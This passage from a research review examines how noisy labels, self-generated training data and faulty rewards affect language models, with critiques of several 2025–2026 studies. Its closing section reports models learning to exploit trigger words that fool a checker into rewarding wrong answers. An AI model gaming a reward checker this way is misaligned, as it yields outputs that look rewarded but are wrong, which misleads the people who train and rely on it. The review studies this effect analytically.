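If wrong labels cause the damage, one remedy is to train only on labels that are likely to be right. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried this on mathematics questions, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the supervisor and the much larger Llama 3 70B as the student. The supervisor answered each question ten times. They used its most common answer as the label and that answer's share of the ten as a measure of confidence, then trained the student only on questions with high confidence.

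Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate, but beyond a certain point the student got worse, because the filter also removed hard questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. Shi and colleagues therefore added a second stage. The student from the first stage answers the discarded questions, the same kind of filter removes its uncertain answers, and a fresh copy of the large model trains on both filtered sets.

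| Training of the student, GSM8K questions | Accuracy, Llama 3 | Gap recovered, Llama 3 | Accuracy, DeepSeek | Gap recovered, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the supervisor's labels | 75.20% | 7.19% | 62.39% | 51.39% |
| Filtered labels | 80.28% | 98.56% | 71.11% | 83.33% |
| Filtered labels and second stage | 81.50% | 120.50% | 72.94% | 90.04% |

GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems. The figures for Llama 3 imply that the supervisor scored about 74.8% and the ceiling model about 80.4%. The gap was less than six points, so an improvement of 6.3 points in accuracy looks very large as a share of it. A student can recover more than 100% of the gap because the ceiling is only the score of a model trained on the reference answers, not the highest possible score. The results in the last row are also the best from several filter settings.

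The filter works because many of the supervisor's wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next. If the supervisor makes a systematic error on a type of question and gives the same wrong answer ten times, the filter will rate that answer highly reliable. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a network on internal activations to judge which weak labels to trust, to try to avoid relying on outputs alone.

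### Names that both models miss

Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, studied where a trained model makes errors. In named entity recognition, a model marks the names in a text and gives each a type, such as person or place. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on texts that large language models had marked. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of names found with the share of marked names that are right.

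| Dataset | Smaller model, correct labels | Smaller model, language model's labels | Language model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |

The smaller model was about as accurate as the model that labelled its training data, and 9 to 17 points less accurate than when it was trained on correct labels.

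The researchers then had the labelling model mark the test texts too, and checked whether the smaller model's errors fell in the same places. The labelling model had also made an error in the same place for 79% of the names that the smaller model missed, 81% of the names with partly wrong boundaries, 63% of the invented names and 55% of the names with the wrong type.

These shares are percentages of the smaller model's errors, whereas Q starts from the labeller's errors, so the shares are not repetition rates. If a labeller missed 100 names and the smaller model missed 50, including 40 that the labeller also missed, the overlap would be 80%, but the smaller model would have repeated only 40% of the labeller's misses.

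The analysis also lacks a control, because the researchers did not report the overlap for the same model trained on correct labels. Some names are hard for any model, such as an unfamiliar company named after an ordinary word, and both models could miss them independently. If the overlap on missed names were 70% with correct labels, most of the 79% would come from names that are hard for both models. Similarly, the lower figure for wrong types could mean that the smaller model learns fewer of these errors from its labels, or that the two models tend to confuse different types.

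Other experiments in the study show that the wrong labels did cause harm. When the researchers used the correct annotations to exclude every wrong label from training, the smaller model scored nearly as well as it did when trained on correct labels. Their practical method, which can ignore a label only when the model's prediction disagrees with it, gained only 0.8 to 2.0 points on average, depending on the dataset. A model that has learned the labeller's habit predicts the same wrong label, so the method keeps that label.

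A cleaner test is to correct the training labels and change nothing else. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) did this for the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. It used a recent language model to relabel the training texts, then retrained three standard systems on them. All three gained several points on test sets that had not been relabelled. The original labels had therefore made the systems less accurate, but the study measured only accuracy, not whether the systems repeated the labelling errors.

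### Random errors against consistent ones

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and consistent label errors in one fine-tuned model that reads a short message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples. Khan and Misri replaced some of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. Random errors could be any wrong option, while consistent errors always replaced an option with the one that models trained on the original labels most often confused with it.

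Accuracy was 86.9% with the original labels. Random errors in 10% of the training labels had no detectable effect, but random errors in 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and in 40% by 8.7 points. Consistent errors in 20% of the labels lowered it by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate.

If the model had repeated the consistent errors at their full rate, it would have given the wrong partner option for about a fifth of the examples it would otherwise get right, lowering accuracy by about 17 percentage points. The measured loss was less than half of that, so the model probably repeated the confusion much less often than it appeared in training. Counting the test answers that matched the partner option would show whether it did, but Khan and Misri report accuracy instead.

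The comparison rests on one run for each kind of error. Khan and Misri also used the test examples to find the most confusable options, which may exaggerate the harm. Unlike the random errors, the consistent errors were concentrated on a single wrong option, and that option was plausible. The researchers point out that they did not run the experiment that would separate these two effects by giving each option a fixed partner chosen at random.

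In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) made a similar comparison using small language models trained from scratch. The training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another the errors in all problems of the same type followed the same false rule. The score was the probability the model gave to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

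A model with 86 million weights gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability when the alternatives contained random errors. When the alternatives followed a false rule as regular as the correct one, the share was 48.8%, which showed no preference for correct solutions. It fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions even against random errors.

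The result for random errors depended on the measure. Comparing the correct solution only with the one wrong solution in the training text gave 77.6%, because the model had spread its remaining probability over many other wrong solutions. Another consistent false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a solution, was an exception. It left the correct answer with 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The figures come from problems in the training text, so they cannot show whether the models would apply the false rules to new problems.

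*Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that could show whether a language model repeats errors on unseen data, but reports no results. It fine-tunes a model on 57 of the 81 sums of two single-digit numbers, with answers that follow a false rule, such as adding 18 to every sum. The model then answers the other 24. If it has learned the rule, it will get these unseen sums wrong too. As a control, another copy of the model trains on answers with a different random amount added to each sum, which it can only memorise. The difference between the two models on the 24 unseen sums measures how much they repeat errors because of a learned rule.

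### Models trained on their own answers

A language model can also label its own training data. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues first trained a small model on two million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer and then trained on its own answers. After repeated rounds, it reached near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit addition. On harder tasks, such as multiplication, errors in one round led to more errors in the next until the process failed, unless the researchers filtered the answers.

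When the model made mistakes on addition, it tended to drop digits near the end of the answer, and its wrong digits were usually off by one. To test how much error the process could withstand, Lee and colleagues added artificial mistakes of these kinds to the training data in round 5 or round 20. For comparison, they replaced some answers with random numbers of the same length. They then ran five more rounds. Errors that resembled the model's own did more harm than random numbers. The model withstood either kind up to a certain level, which was higher in round 20 than in round 5.

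The model also memorised its own mistakes. When the researchers retested it on the 19-digit sums it had answered wrongly and then trained on, its accuracy on them fell over successive rounds. Yet it often kept improving on longer sums, having memorised the wrong answers as exceptions, much like the addition model in *Reason to Rote*.

Another of their experiments helps to separate memorising mistakes from learning a pattern in them. They trained ten models on sums of up to 10 digits, had each one label between 10,000 and a million 11-digit sums, and trained it on these answers. Each model saw the same total number of 11-digit examples, so those with smaller sets saw each answer more often. Among models that had started with less than 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums, those with larger sets did worse on new sums of 11 and 12 digits. For the more accurate models, the size of the set had no clear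 effect. In the less accurate models, then, many different mistakes seen a few times did more harm than a few mistakes seen many times, as would be expected if the harm comes from learning the pattern in the mistakes rather than memorising individual ones.

The most effective filter for multiplication kept an answer only if at least four of five models gave it. Lee and colleagues trained these models from different random starting points. For products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, single models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the filter were right. The filter cannot remove mistakes that all the models share, and a similar limit applies to the ten repeated answers from Shi and colleagues' supervisor.

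The overall error rate is a poor guide to how much harm a model's self-written labels will do. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of vision-language models that improve themselves, measures how far the label errors coincide with the model's existing failures. It argues that errors unrelated to the input leave the best answer unchanged even at substantial noise rates, but errors on questions the model already gets wrong reinforce its mistakes.

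### Faulty rewards

Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a reward. The model tries an answer, a checker judges it, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. A checker can make consistent errors too. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested checkers that accepted wrong answers containing a trigger, such as the word "Certainly" or "python". When the trigger always worked, training stalled at a mediocre level with "Certainly" and collapsed with "python". When "python" worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

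Comparing the rewards explains this. If the trigger always works, a wrong answer that contains it earns as much as a correct one and is easier to produce. If the trigger works half the time, a correct answer earns twice as much on average as a wrong one that contains it. As with labels, occasional errors do little damage as long as the correct answer is still the better choice on average.

The effect also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) asked each model the same question 96 times and rewarded its most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new questions when almost all the rewards were wrong in this way. Llama models learned to earn the rewards but did worse on new questions, which the paper interprets as overfitting to the wrong answers.

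Later training with reliable rewards can undo the damage from wrong examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a language model with about a billion weights on GSM8K solutions containing realistic mistakes they had inserted. Accuracy on the test questions fell from 43.61% with correct solutions to an average of 13.80% when every solution had an error in its reasoning, its final answer or both. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers then raised accuracy to about 60%, whatever share of the earlier solutions had been wrong, compared with 60.71% when they had all been correct.
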